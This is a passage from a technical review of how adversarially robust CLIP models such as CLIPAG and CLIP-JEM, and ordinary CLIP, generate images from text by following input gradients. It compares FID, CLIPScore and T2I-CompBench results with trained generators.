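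These limits again concern only the size of the gradients, but the off-manifold argument gives a plausible reason for their direction. FARE has to keep the original vectors for clean images, so it must preserve the differences between real images that the original encoder detects. It does not need to preserve reactions to changes that never occur in real images, and removing those reactions lowers the loss under attack. The rows of $J(x)$ should then resemble visible changes. Which visible change appears for a given text depends on the match between image and text vectors, which CLIP learned in pretraining and FARE largely keeps. The off-manifold argument would also explain why FARE improved the reconstructions from DINO, which has no text encoder.

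Repeating the CIFAR-10 on- and off-manifold measurements on CLIP could test this. If CLIP behaves like those classifiers, its gradients should become clearer as the perturbation budget used in training grows, then less clear once training also suppresses visible differences. CLIPAG relies on clear gradients appearing at a small budget. Training FARE models that differ only in their budget, at more values than the existing 2/255 and 4/255, would show where clarity peaks.

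## Can a robust CLIP draw an image from text without a generator?

A robust CLIP can draw an image from text without a generator, although the results are often unrealistic. Ganz and Elad turned CLIPAG into a text-to-image system by starting from a blurry image and changing its pixels until CLIPAG's score for the prompt was high. The system contains no neural network that learned to output images. Its landscapes and fantasy scenes can look good, but its images score poorly when compared with real photographs, and it sometimes fails on people and rooms.

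### The procedure

Santurkar and colleagues had already made images this way with a robust classifier, which limited them to the classes it knew. CLIPAG's score accepts any text. The procedure has six steps:

1. Shrink the photos of Tiny-ImageNet to 16 × 16 pixels and fit a Gaussian mixture to them, with one Gaussian for each of the 200 classes. This happens only once, before there is any prompt.
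2. Draw $M$ random images from each Gaussian and enlarge all $200 \times M$ of them to 224 × 224.
3. Compute each candidate's CLIP similarity to the prompt, and keep the best one as the starting image $x_0$.
4. Make several copies of the current image and alter each one at random. The alterations are random crops and DiffAugment, a set of changes to an image's color, position and completeness.
5. Compute CLIPAG's similarity between each copy and the prompt, and change the original pixels in the direction that raises the average.
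6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the image has had 1,000 updates.

With $B$ copies, random alterations $T_{k,1}, \dots, T_{k,B}$ and step size $\eta$, a plain gradient version of the update is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \nabla_x \cos\big(\phi(T_{k,b}(x)), \psi(t)\big)\Big|_{x = x_k}$$

By the chain rule, each term in the sum is the input gradient at an altered copy, carried back to the original pixels:

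$$\left(\frac{\partial T_{k,b}}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} g(T_{k,b}(x_k), t)$$

For example, if $T_{k,b}$ shifts the image ten pixels to the right, this operation shifts the gradient ten pixels back to the left. If $T_{k,b}$ blanks out a region, that copy contributes nothing to the gradient there.

Ganz and Elad do not give values for $M$, $B$ or $\eta$. Croce and colleagues reran the updates with TeCoA and FARE models, using 32 copies and an initial step size of 0.1. They replaced the plain step with the Adam optimizer, which adapts each pixel's step to the recent size of its gradient.

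The procedure optimizes only the similarity, without the penalty on differences between neighboring pixels that some CLIP-based tools add to suppress noise. Ganz and Elad also describe no limit on how far the image may move from its starting point, whereas Santurkar and colleagues and Croce and colleagues both set one. The starting image therefore affects the final picture only through the path the updates take.

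### From blobs to a clock tower

Ganz and Elad show three stages of the process for several captions, including "The tower in town has a clock displayed on it."

The starting image is the random sample with the highest CLIP similarity to this caption. These samples are mostly colorful blobs. At 16 × 16 pixels, an image has only 768 values, compared with 150,528 in the final picture, so the starting image can set the rough layout and colors but can't contain a clock. Santurkar and colleagues used more detailed starting images for their classifier, shrinking their ImageNet photos only to 56 × 56 pixels.

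By the intermediate stage, the image contains most of the large-scale content, and the remaining updates mainly add fine detail. The finished picture also includes lettering that resembles the words "town" and "tower", although the prompt did not ask for text.

Rerunning the same caption gives a somewhat different picture, because both the starting image and the alterations are random. Ganz and Elad made six versions each of a futuristic city and a hidden garden to show this variation, but did not measure it. The updates move the image toward a maximum of the score, and nothing in the objective rewards variety. In their later paper on CLIP-JEM, Ganz and Elad explain that plain gradient steps find the peaks of a distribution and do not sample from all of it.

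### Starting from noise

Ganz and Elad also started from random Gaussian noise to test how much the Gaussian mixture matters. The prompts included a surrealist painting, a wire sculpture of a ballet dancer and a digital illustration of a city at night. CLIPAG produced meaningful pictures from both starting points, so the content does not have to come from the mixture.

The comparison is a single figure without scores, and both versions used augmentation. Croce and colleagues' text inversions are stronger evidence that a robust CLIP doesn't need a helpful starting image, because they started from an almost uniform gray image and used no augmentation.

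The mixture may still make the pictures more realistic, since it supplies colors and layouts typical of photographs. The noise test used only prompts for artworks, where a lack of realism is hard to notice. Ganz and Elad report no FID for images started from noise, so it is unclear how much the mixture contributes to their main results.

### Scores on MS-COCO

For the main test, Ganz and Elad generated 30,000 images from MS-COCO captions and compared their scores with published scores for other text-to-image models. Two of these, StackGAN and AttnGAN, are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make images that a second network classifies as real. DALL-E and CogView build an image piece by piece as a sequence. The last baseline is the diffusion model from *GLIDE* (2021).

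| Model | Parameters | Trained on MS-COCO | Inception Score | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackGAN | – | Yes | 8.5 | 74.1 | – |
| AttnGAN | 230 million | Yes | 23.3 | 35.5 | 27.7 |
| CogView | 4 billion | Yes | 18.2 | 27.1 | 33.2 |
| DALL-E | 12 billion | No | 17.9 | 27.5 | – |
| GLIDE | 6 billion | No | – | 12.2 | – |
| CLIPAG | 150 million | No | 18.7 | 42.3 | 34.7 |

CLIPAG ranks very differently on the three scores. It beats only StackGAN on FID, is slightly above DALL-E and CogView on Inception Score, and has the highest CLIPScore in the table.

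As explained earlier, FID is safer than the Inception Score for images made by following gradients. The table gives another reason to distrust the Inception Score, because AttnGAN beats both DALL-E and CogView on it by about five points despite having a clearly worse FID. CLIPAG's Inception Score is only 0.8 points higher than DALL-E's.

Ganz and Elad suspect that CLIPAG's FID is poor because its pictures tend to be colorful and artistic, while MS-COCO consists of everyday photos. They suggest adjusting the prompts but did not try this on MS-COCO. A prefix asking for a photograph would be easy to test and might help, since prefixes such as "oil painting of" and "a pencil drawing of" strongly changed the pictures' style in another experiment.

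Another useful check would be to blur the images before computing FID. *NÜWA* (2021), which introduces a generator for images and video, reports FID at several levels of blur. With level 2 blur, CogView's FID improved from 27.1 to 13.9, while AttnGAN's worsened from 35.2 to 72.0. This suggests that CogView's errors were mostly in fine detail and AttnGAN's were in the larger shapes. The same measurement would help separate unnatural texture from unnatural content in CLIPAG's images.

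CLIPAG's lead in CLIPScore is weak evidence because the scores may have been computed with different CLIP models. The baselines' scores match those in *NÜWA* almost exactly, so Ganz and Elad probably took them from there or from a common source. *NÜWA* does not specify which CLIP model it used, and Ganz and Elad do not specify theirs for the 30,000 images. In the CLIPDraw test, changing the scoring model from ConvNext to ViT-H/14 lowered the average for the same CLIPAG drawings (made with augmentation) from 36.0 to 32.0, a much larger difference than CLIPAG's lead of 1.5 over CogView.

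The comparison on 100 captions avoids this problem, because Ganz and Elad scored all the images with the same ViT-H/14:

| Method | Similarity |
|---|---|
| VQGAN guided by ordinary CLIP | 33.4 |
| VQGAN guided by CLIPAG | 34.3 |
| CLIPAG changing pixels directly | 36.8 |

Removing the generator raised the score by 2.5 points, which Ganz and Elad consider impressive. We should expect some increase even if the pictures got no better, because without VQGAN's restrictions the updates can use any pixel pattern that raises the similarity, including patterns that no photo would contain. The scores of real MS-COCO photos against their own captions would be a useful comparison, since a generated picture that scores much higher than a real one probably does so because of such patterns.

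An experiment in *GLIDE* shows that this concern is realistic. The researchers steered their diffusion model in two ways. One followed the gradient of a CLIP model trained on noisy images. The other, classifier-free guidance, used only the diffusion model and amplified the difference between its predictions with and without the caption. CLIP guidance was able to raise the CLIP score much more, but people preferred the other images. They then rated both kinds of image, and unguided ones, in pairs, which gave these Elo scores:

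| Guidance | Realism | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 71% of the time for realism and 62% for the match with the caption. The researchers suspect that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model used for scoring. CLIP guidance still improved the match with the caption considerably compared with no guidance, so the gradient was useful even though it could be exploited.

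Their CLIP model had no adversarial training, so CLIPAG may be less prone to this. But CLIPAG also depends far more on the gradient, since it has no diffusion model to keep the image realistic. Ganz and Elad did not ask people to rate the pictures, so the high CLIPScore alone doesn't show that CLIPAG's pictures match their captions better than CogView's do.

### Typical failures

Ganz and Elad describe three kinds of failure.

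Some images have a cartoonish style that the prompt did not ask for, including those of a magical underwater palace, a vibrant fiesta and a group of animals having a picnic. One proposed explanation is that words such as "magical" push the picture in this direction, which is plausible because web images with such captions are often illustrations. The objective also doesn't penalize strong colors or simplified shapes. Oversaturation was worst in the short runs with a ConvNext encoder, so it depends partly on the architecture.

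Another failure is that CLIPAG puts writing in its pictures. Besides "town" and "tower", it produced letters resembling "fiesta" in the fiesta picture. Web images often contain words that also appear in their captions, so CLIP can learn to match the two. Adversarial training does little to prevent this, because a tiny perturbation can't create or erase legible letters. Scoring the picture with a second CLIP model may not help either, because that model has probably learned to match written words to captions too.

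Finally, some scenes are incoherent. The examples are an old woman raising her hand on a bench, two chefs in a kitchen with a colleague on the phone, a bathroom with a shower and a sink, and a counter next to a stove. All four need their parts arranged in a particular way, while a mountain lake or a waterfall still looks right if its parts move around. Most of the successful examples are scenery. MS-COCO has many captions about people and rooms, which the method handles worst.

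CLIP itself may be part of the cause. In the CLIP-JEM paper, Ganz and Elad mention CLIP's known weakness with spatial relations, so a picture can score well with the right objects in the wrong places. Random cropping could make this worse. The encoder compares each crop with the whole prompt, so the average score can rise if every part of the picture contains both a shower and a sink. The cropping explanation is an inference, and cropping can't be the only cause of such repetition, because Kaur and colleagues got overlapping solar dishes from a smoothed classifier by averaging over noisy copies rather than crops.

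### What "generator-free" means

CLIPAG draws without a generator in the sense that no neural network in the system turns text or random numbers into a picture, and CLIPAG's weights do not change while it draws. But the system has other sources of information about what images look like.

The Gaussian mixture is itself a simple generative model, fitted to real photos. Its size depends on the type of covariance matrix, which Ganz and Elad do not specify. With full matrices, 200 Gaussians over 768 values have about 59 million parameters, compared with 88 million in CLIPAG's image encoder. With diagonal matrices, they have only about 300,000. Ganz and Elad's figure of 150 million parameters covers only CLIPAG, not the mixture. The mixture helps but is not essential, since the method also works when it starts from noise.

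Augmentation contributes more. It involves no training, but it favors content that survives cropping, shifting and recoloring. When Ganz and Elad later retrained CLIPAG on a larger ConvNext as a baseline for CLIP-JEM, augmentation improved its FID from 82.0 to 47.6. The realism of the pictures therefore depends heavily on augmentation as well as on the robust gradients. Robust training may not be necessary, since D'Orazio et al. make images from text with a frozen ordinary CLIP in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*.

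Most of CLIPAG's knowledge about how things look must come from its training data, about two billion image-caption pairs. *NÜWA*'s generator was pretrained on only 2.9 million image-text pairs and some video data. It reached an FID of 12.9 on MS-COCO, with the advantages of fine-tuning on that dataset and using CLIP to choose the best of 60 images per caption. CLIPAG therefore still needs a huge collection of captioned images, even though it doesn't require training a generator.

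CLIPAG's 150 million parameters, one-eightieth of DALL-E's, take little memory to store, but drawing a picture with them takes many passes through the image encoder. With 32 copies and 1,000 updates, a single picture takes 32,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, whereas a GAN needs one forward pass through its generator. Ganz and Elad don't report how long CLIPAG takes to draw a picture.

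## Does training CLIP against its own generated images make them realistic?

Training CLIP against its own generated images makes them much more realistic, though trained image generators still do better. CLIPAG trains only on real photos and slightly altered versions of them, so nothing in its loss lowers the scores of the images people later generate with it. CLIP-JEM, Ganz and Elad's successor to CLIPAG, generates images during training and learns to score them below real photos with the same captions. With the same architecture, this improved the FID on MS-COCO from 47.6 to 26.7, even though CLIP-JEM used no multiview augmentation. "JEM" stands for joint energy model, a classifier that also models which images are likely.

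### Energy-based models

An *energy-based model* is a network that assigns each image $x$ a number $E_\theta(x)$, called its energy. Low energy means high probability:

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{\exp(-E_\theta(x))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \int \exp(-E_\theta(x))\,dx$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, because the integral covers every possible image, but training doesn't require its value. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, include a short derivation:

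1. Real images should be probable, so the loss is the average of $-\log p_\theta(x) = E_\theta(x) + \log Z(\theta)$ over real images.
2. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to the weights equals minus the average of $\nabla_\theta E_\theta$ over images sampled from the model itself.
3. The gradient of the loss is therefore a difference between two averages:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{x^+ \sim \text{data}}\left[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x^+)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x^- \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x^-)\right]$$

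Each training step lowers the energy of real images, called positives, and raises the energy of the model's own samples, called negatives. If the samples had the same distribution as real images, the two effects would cancel on average and the weights would stop changing.

The usual way to draw samples is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts from random pixels and repeats

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla_x E_\theta(x_i) + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha I)$$

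Without the noise $\epsilon$, sampling would be gradient descent toward the nearest low-energy image. Each step uses the derivative of the energy with respect to the pixels, so the quality of the model's input gradients limits the quality of the samples.

A *joint energy model* obtains the energy from an ordinary classifier. If $f_y(x)$ is the classifier's output for class $y$ before the softmax, the energy of an image with a label is $E_\theta(x,y) = -f_y(x)$. Summing over the labels gives $p_\theta(x) \propto \sum_y \exp(f_y(x))$, and the log-probability splits into two parts:

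$$\log p_\theta(x,y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \log p_\theta(x)$$

Ordinary classifier training improves only the first part, while joint training improves both. Adding the same number to all of a classifier's outputs for an image leaves $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ unchanged but changes $p_\theta(x)$, so a classifier can be very accurate and still give absurd images a high probability.

Training a model against its own generated images has been hard to do at scale. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the instability and poor samples of joint energy models to training with SGLD. Ganz and Elad note that these models had worked well mainly on small datasets such as CIFAR-10.

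### How CLIP-JEM is trained

CLIP-JEM's energy for an image and a text is minus their cosine similarity:

$$E(x,t) = -\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t))$$

Lowering the energy by changing the pixels therefore means following the input gradient, exactly as in CLIPAG's drawing procedure. The text encoder stays frozen. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of real images $x_k$ with captions $t_k$.
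2. Attack the images with five steps of PGD, using an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0 and a step size of 1.5. The attack raises CLIP's contrastive loss, which makes each image match its own caption less well. The loss on the attacked images is $L_{\text{adv}}$.
3. For each caption in a smaller batch, start from an image of uniform random noise. Update its pixels 50 times with the AdamW optimizer to improve its match with the caption. These drawn images $\tilde{x}_k$ are the negatives.
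4. Put the real and drawn images together and compute the energy loss $L_{\text{energy}}$.
5. Update the image encoder to lower $L_{\text{adv}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{energy}}$.

(One sentence of the paper describes the attack as raising the similarity, but the algorithm and the formula both lower it.)

The energy loss is a cross-entropy in which each caption has to pick out its own real image. With $\tau$ for CLIP's temperature, it can be written as

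$$L_{\text{energy}} = -\sum_k \log \frac{\exp(\cos(\phi(x_k), \psi(t_k))/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(\phi(x_j), \psi(t_k))/\tau) + \sum_j \exp(\cos(\phi(\tilde{x}_j), \psi(t_k))/\tau)}$$

The first sum in the denominator contains the real images, as in CLIP's pretraining, and the second contains the drawn ones. If a drawn image matches the caption almost as well as the photo, the loss is large, so training lowers that image's score. The next image then has to be drawn differently to score well. GANs work similarly, but they use a separate network to make the images.

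Ganz and Elad replaced SGLD with AdamW to save time. SGLD needs hundreds of steps per sample, and earlier joint energy models avoided most of these steps by storing thousands of samples and refining them throughout training. That works for a fixed list of classes, but a caption from the web almost never appears twice. AdamW adapts the step size for each pixel value and can produce a usable image in 50 steps.

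To keep some of SGLD's randomness, the researchers compute each gradient at a slightly noisy copy of the image. For small noise $\beta n$,

$$\nabla_x E(x + \beta n, t) \approx \nabla_x E(x,t) + \beta H n$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy. The update thus contains random noise, but $H$ makes it stronger in some directions than in others, unlike the uniform noise in SGLD.

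CLIP-JEM is only loosely a probability model. Ganz and Elad define the probability of an image-text pair as $\exp(\cos)/Z$, without a temperature. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the most probable image is at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as the least probable one. Nearly all possible images look like static, so true samples would almost always be static too. The method works because AdamW searches for images with the highest scores instead of drawing true samples. This is an inference from the formula, but it helps explain why the pictures for one prompt look so alike.

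The researchers trained four versions for 20,000 steps on DataComp, a large set of image-caption pairs. One was a ViT-B/32, and the others were convolutional ConvNext encoders in sizes base (B), large (L) and XXL. For ConvNext-L, each training step used 128 attacked images and 16 generated ones. The attack took five steps per image, or 640 passes through the encoder in total, and generation took 50 steps per image, or 800 passes, so generation accounted for more than half of these passes. Training the XXL version took ten days on eight A40 GPUs.

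After training, generating an image takes 50 AdamW updates, starting from uniform noise. The process doesn't need the Gaussian mixture that CLIPAG starts from, or altered copies of the image. Each image takes 2.4 seconds on an A40 with ConvNext-L and 4.5 seconds with the XXL version.

### The comparison with CLIPAG

To isolate the effect of the energy loss, Ganz and Elad retrained CLIPAG on a ConvNext-L with CLIP-JEM's settings and only removed the energy loss. They then generated 30,000 images from MS-COCO captions with each model and used a ViT-B/32 CLIP to compute the CLIPScore:

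| Model | Augmentation | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, ConvNext-L | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG, ConvNext-L | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM, ViT-B/32 | No | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNext-B | No | 34.8 | 31.6 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNext-L | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNext-XXL | No | 23.4 | 33.5 |

Without augmentation, adding the energy loss to the ConvNext-L lowered the FID by 55.3 points, from 82.0 to 26.7. Augmentation lowered CLIPAG's FID by only 34.4 points. The retrained baseline may not be the strongest CLIPAG, because Ganz and Elad's original had an FID of 42.3 with a smaller encoder and half the perturbation budget. But every ConvNext version of CLIP-JEM also has a lower FID than the original.

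Augmentation raised CLIPAG's CLIPScore above that of CLIP-JEM with the same architecture, but CLIP-JEM's pictures had a much better FID. Ganz and Elad's explanation is that augmentation produces unrealistic pictures that closely match the text.

The FID of 82.0 shows that following CLIPAG's gradients from a single view doesn't lead to realistic photos. Ganz and Elad conclude from the score that the gradients are poor, but FID measures the realism of the finished pictures, not whether a person can recognize anything in the gradients. A gradient can add a recognizable dog at every step and still produce a garish cartoon.

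Some of CLIP-JEM's advantage may also come from having trained for one specific way of drawing, and not from better gradients in general. It trains on the images that this drawing process produces. CLIPAG's adversarial training covers only an $\ell_2$ distance of 3 around each photo, while the uniform noise that drawing starts from is, at 224 × 224 pixels, about 112 away from even a plain gray image. CLIPAG has therefore never trained on images like those at the start of the process.

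Other uses of CLIP-JEM suggest that the benefit is broader. Ganz and Elad put it into CLIPDraw and VQGAN+CLIP without augmentation. Its pictures were much better than those made with an ordinary CLIP, and comparable to what the ordinary CLIP produced with augmentation. They also used CLIP-JEM to steer a diffusion model that had learned to generate ImageNet photos without any text. At each of 25 steps, they moved the model's current estimate $\hat{x}_0$ of the finished image along the input gradient:

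$$\hat{x}_0 \leftarrow \hat{x}_0 + s\, g(\hat{x}_0, t)$$

In the examples, this turned random photos into pictures that matched the prompts. But all three tests consist of selected pictures, and none includes CLIPAG, so they don't show how much of the success is due to the energy loss.

### Both losses are necessary

In an ablation, Ganz and Elad trained one model with only the energy loss, one with only the adversarial loss, and one with both, each for at most 1,000 steps. They then used each model to generate images from 16 MS-COCO captions. The energy loss alone produced no meaningful images. The adversarial loss alone produced meaningful but unrealistic images, and the combination produced the best ones.

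Adversarial training therefore seems to provide the recognizable content, and the energy loss makes it look more real. This fits the finding in *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) that ordinary joint energy models are far less robust than adversarially trained classifiers. If the encoder is easy to fool, the optimizer can raise the score with invisible patterns. The generated images used as negatives will then be mostly noise, and training on them teaches the encoder little about what makes a picture realistic.

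Sixteen pictures per model are enough to show such a large difference, but the runs were at most a twentieth as long as the main ones. The energy loss alone might eventually produce meaningful pictures if training remained stable.

Architecture matters nearly as much as the losses. The ViT-B/32 and the ConvNext-B both have 88 million parameters in the image encoder, but the ViT's FID is 68.3 and the ConvNext's is 34.8. The ViT's pictures contain a grid of square patches, like the gradients of other vision transformers, and Ganz and Elad suspect that convolutional networks are better suited to images. The gap may not be due to architecture alone, because the ViT started from OpenAI's weights, the ConvNext models started from weights pretrained on LAION-2B, and their batch sizes differed.

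The ViT version has the highest CLIPScore in the table despite its poor FID. The model that computed the scores was also a ViT-B/32, so patterns specific to this architecture may have inflated the result.

### The distance to trained generators

CLIP-JEM ranks in the middle of the older generators by published FID. The XXL version scores 23.4, almost the same as the 23.3 of a latent diffusion model with 1.45 billion parameters, although that model reaches 12.6 with classifier-free guidance. GigaGAN, with about a billion parameters, reaches 9.1. Ganz and Elad give the XXL version's size as 846 million parameters, but they count only the image encoder.

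Newer generators do better at similar sizes. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) reports an FID of 19.34 for a model with 218 million parameters, compared with 26.7 for CLIP-JEM's 200-million-parameter version. *CoRe* (2026) lists several recent models with FIDs of about 10. The newer models' FIDs don't come from the evaluation code that Ganz and Elad used, and *CoRe* warns that FID depends on image resolution, processing of the reference photos and choice of guidance.

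FID on MS-COCO has also become a poor guide to which generator is best. In *CoRe*, fine-tuning on synthetic images raised the models' FIDs to between 28 and 33, worse than the FID of CLIP-JEM's ConvNext-L version, because it moved their output away from ordinary photos. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* similarly argues that FID on MS-COCO favors models trained on captions and images that resemble those in MS-COCO.

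Energy-based training has achieved better results with image classifiers. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025), an earlier version of Yin and colleagues' work, describes a ConvNeXt-Large that surpasses the diffusion models ADM and LDM on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. That model generates images of a fixed list of classes, which is easier than generating them from arbitrary text. Still, its results suggest that energy-based training can produce better pictures than CLIP-JEM's.

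### Colors, shapes and positions

T2I-CompBench tests whether a generator can combine several details correctly. Its prompts describe objects with particular colors, shapes or textures, spatial relations (one object to the left of another), non-spatial relations (one person speaking to another), and complex mixtures of these. A question-answering model checks colors, shapes and textures in the generated pictures, an object detector checks positions, and CLIP scores the non-spatial relations.

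Ganz and Elad compared CLIP-JEM with Stable Diffusion, a family of diffusion models, and with methods that help Stable Diffusion combine objects. These baselines all date from before 2024. For a current comparison, Khan, Chen and Song (2026), in *Draw and Tell*, tested FLUX.2 [klein], an open diffusion model with 4 billion parameters, also with ten pictures per prompt. All scores are out of 100, and the averages cover the six categories shown:

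| Model | Color | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Non-spatial | Complex | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 49.2 | 13.4 | 31.3 | 33.9 | 36.8 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 64.0 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 14.6 | 31.1 | 34.0 | 41.4 |
| CLIP-JEM, ViT-B/32 | 53.1 | 51.6 | 55.7 | 2.6 | 33.4 | 29.0 | 37.6 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNext-XXL | 56.7 | 50.2 | 61.3 | 8.4 | 32.1 | 31.3 | 40.0 |
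| FLUX.2 [klein] | 80.5 | 56.3 | 70.7 | 38.2 | 30.8 | 36.8 | 52.2 |

CLIP-JEM beats Stable Diffusion 2 on average and comes close to Attend-and-Excite, a method that adjusts Stable Diffusion 2 so it doesn't leave out objects. Ganz and Elad attribute this to training the encoder both to distinguish captions and to generate images. FLUX.2 [klein] is 12 points ahead of the best CLIP-JEM, with the largest gaps in spatial relations and color. The best current systems are probably further ahead, since FLUX.2 [klein] is a small model. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) compares large commercial generators, such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.0, on a newer test.

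The non-spatial scores deserve little weight. FLUX.2 [klein] scores slightly lower than Stable Diffusion 2 on them, so they hardly separate old generators from new ones. This is also the only category scored using CLIP, and all four versions of CLIP-JEM have the highest scores in it. They optimized their pictures against a CLIP score, so their lead may not reflect better pictures.

The benchmark also doesn't measure realism. The ViT version beats Stable Diffusion 2 on average despite having an FID of 68.3. The XXL version is almost ten times as large as ConvNext-B and has a much better FID, but their average scores are 40.0 and 39.8. Scaling up thus made the pictures look more real but hardly improved how well they combine details.

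Spatial relations are CLIP-JEM's clearest weakness. Its best score of 8.4 is below even Stable Diffusion 2's 13.4. Ganz and Elad think CLIP-JEM inherited this weakness from CLIP. The frozen text encoder is probably part of the problem. If it gives "a cat left of a dog" and "a dog left of a cat" nearly the same vector, no change to the image encoder can make the two drawings differ much. All 23 trained generators tested in *Everything in Its Place* (2026) also did worse on relative positions and on objects that partly hide one another than on including the right objects.

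### Little variety

CLIP-JEM's images for the same prompt look similar. Ganz and Elad kept the noise added during generation small to keep the process stable, so most of the variation comes from the random starting image. They suggest trying more noise or different starting images.

The FID results hardly reflect this problem. The 30,000 pictures came from many different captions, so the set can be varied even if each caption always gives nearly the same picture. One could measure the variety within captions directly by generating many pictures from each caption and comparing them.

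### CLIP-JEM as a judge of images

If the energy loss works as intended, CLIP-JEM's score should fall when an image becomes less realistic. Ganz and Elad tested this on TEdBench, a collection of photos with instructions for editing them. They scored edits by Imagic (a good editing model), the unedited photos, and pure noise against the text describing the desired result. They then attacked the images at a budget of 2/255, lowering the scores of the good edits and raising those of the unedited photos and the noise.

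| Image | Ordinary CLIP | Ordinary CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagic edit | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| No edit | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

Under attack, the ordinary CLIP scored pure noise well above a good edit. CLIP-JEM still ranked edited photos, unedited photos and noise in the right order, but the gap between edited and unedited photos shrank from 0.021 to 0.009, so a stronger attack might well reverse them. The test did not include CLIPAG, which is trained with the adversarial loss alone, so this robustness could come entirely from that loss.

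Another experiment comes closer to testing the energy loss. The researchers blended the Imagic edits with increasing amounts of uniform noise. The ordinary CLIP gave noisier versions higher scores until noise made up 45% of the image, while CLIP-JEM's scores fell as the noise increased. CLIP-JEM's training may have prepared it for this kind of damage in particular, because its negatives start as uniform noise and may retain some of it. Blurred images or images with distorted anatomy would be a harder test of whether the score measures realism in general.

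### Do joint energy models see more as people do?

Chang Ortega and colleagues studied this in image classifiers, not in CLIP. They trained 11 joint energy models that differed only in a number $\alpha$, which sets the balance between classifying images and modeling which images are likely. At $\alpha = 0$ the model is a pure classifier, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is purely generative. They compared the models with people on six benchmarks:

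- which of two distorted image patches looks closer to the original;
- how glossy a surface looks;
- how often people disagree about what an ambiguous image shows;
- which distorted images people get wrong;
- whether an object's shape or its texture decides what people see when the two conflict;
- which parts of a photo people find most useful for recognizing the object.

The best model was always a mixture. The best $\alpha$ was 0.3 for the useful parts of a photo, 0.8 for people's disagreements, and about 0.5 or 0.6 in the other four cases.

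The result for gloss contradicts an earlier comparison, between models with different architectures, in which a generative model matched people better than a classifier did. With the architecture fixed, the pure classifier matched people better than the purely generative model, and an even mixture did best. In the test with conflicting cues, the preference for shape rose steadily with $\alpha$. The best setting was still a mixture, apparently because the researchers also considered accuracy, and a purely generative model never learns to classify images.

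The benchmark on the useful parts of a photo comes closest to measuring perceptually aligned gradients. It compares maps of the regions that influence the model with maps of where people clicked. The pure classifier's maps were scattered, those at $\alpha = 0.3$ concentrated on the object, and those at higher values became less focused again. These maps show which regions influence the model, but not whether its input gradient looks like the object. The ImageNet models also worked on a compressed version of each image from a pretrained autoencoder, so their gradients do not apply directly to pixels. None of the 11 models was adversarially trained.

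Ganz and Elad used an energy weight of 0.1 for all four CLIP-JEM architectures. If the balance matters as much for CLIP as it did for these classifiers, the gradients should be clearest at some intermediate weight. To test this, researchers could train several CLIP-JEM models with different weights and ask people what they recognize in the raw gradients. They could then check whether the weight that gives the most realistic pictures also gives the most recognizable gradients.

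## Can an ordinary CLIP do the same without robust training?

An ordinary CLIP can also produce recognizable images from text if the method restricts how the image changes. Three methods do this with CLIP's weights frozen. All three favor large shapes and colors over fine detail, at least early on, which makes it harder to raise CLIP's score with pixel-level noise. The best reached an FID of 72.5 on MS-COCO, clearly worse than CLIPAG's 42.3. These methods only filter the model's input gradients, which remain as noisy as before and are not perceptually aligned.

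### Random alterations and smoothness penalties

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, start from random noise and change the pixels to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_A\left[\cos(\phi(A(x)), \psi(t))\right] - \alpha\,\text{TV}(x) - \beta\,\|x\|_1$$

The first term is the similarity averaged over random alterations $A$, as in CLIPAG's procedure, which rotate, shift, rescale and recolor the image, and add noise half the time. TV is the total variation, the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels, so subtracting it discourages static. The last term discourages large pixel values.

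The image's resolution also increases during the run. It is 64 × 64 pixels for the first 900 steps, 128 × 128 until step 1,800, and 224 × 224 until the run ends at step 3,400. The layout therefore has to form before fine detail can appear.

Most of the published images come from a ViT-B/16. They include a panda as a mad scientist and actors whom a person can recognize. In a test for gender bias, Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images of "A successful student in university" and had a different CLIP, a ViT-B/32, classify them. It labelled 98% of them as men. When the prompt specified a male or female student, the labels matched the prompt more than 99% of the time. The second CLIP could therefore identify the specified gender from the images, although two CLIP models may share weaknesses.

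The amount of pretraining data seemed to matter. Kazemi and colleagues compared ResNet-50 CLIPs trained on 400 million, 15 million and 12 million image-caption pairs, and the models trained on less data produced poor images. They compared only example pictures, and the datasets also differ in content, so the researchers suggest only as a hypothesis that scale plays a role.

Some errors resemble those of the robust models. For "A big dog chasing a small kitten", the method drew a big kitten chasing a small dog.

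### Adding up components of every size

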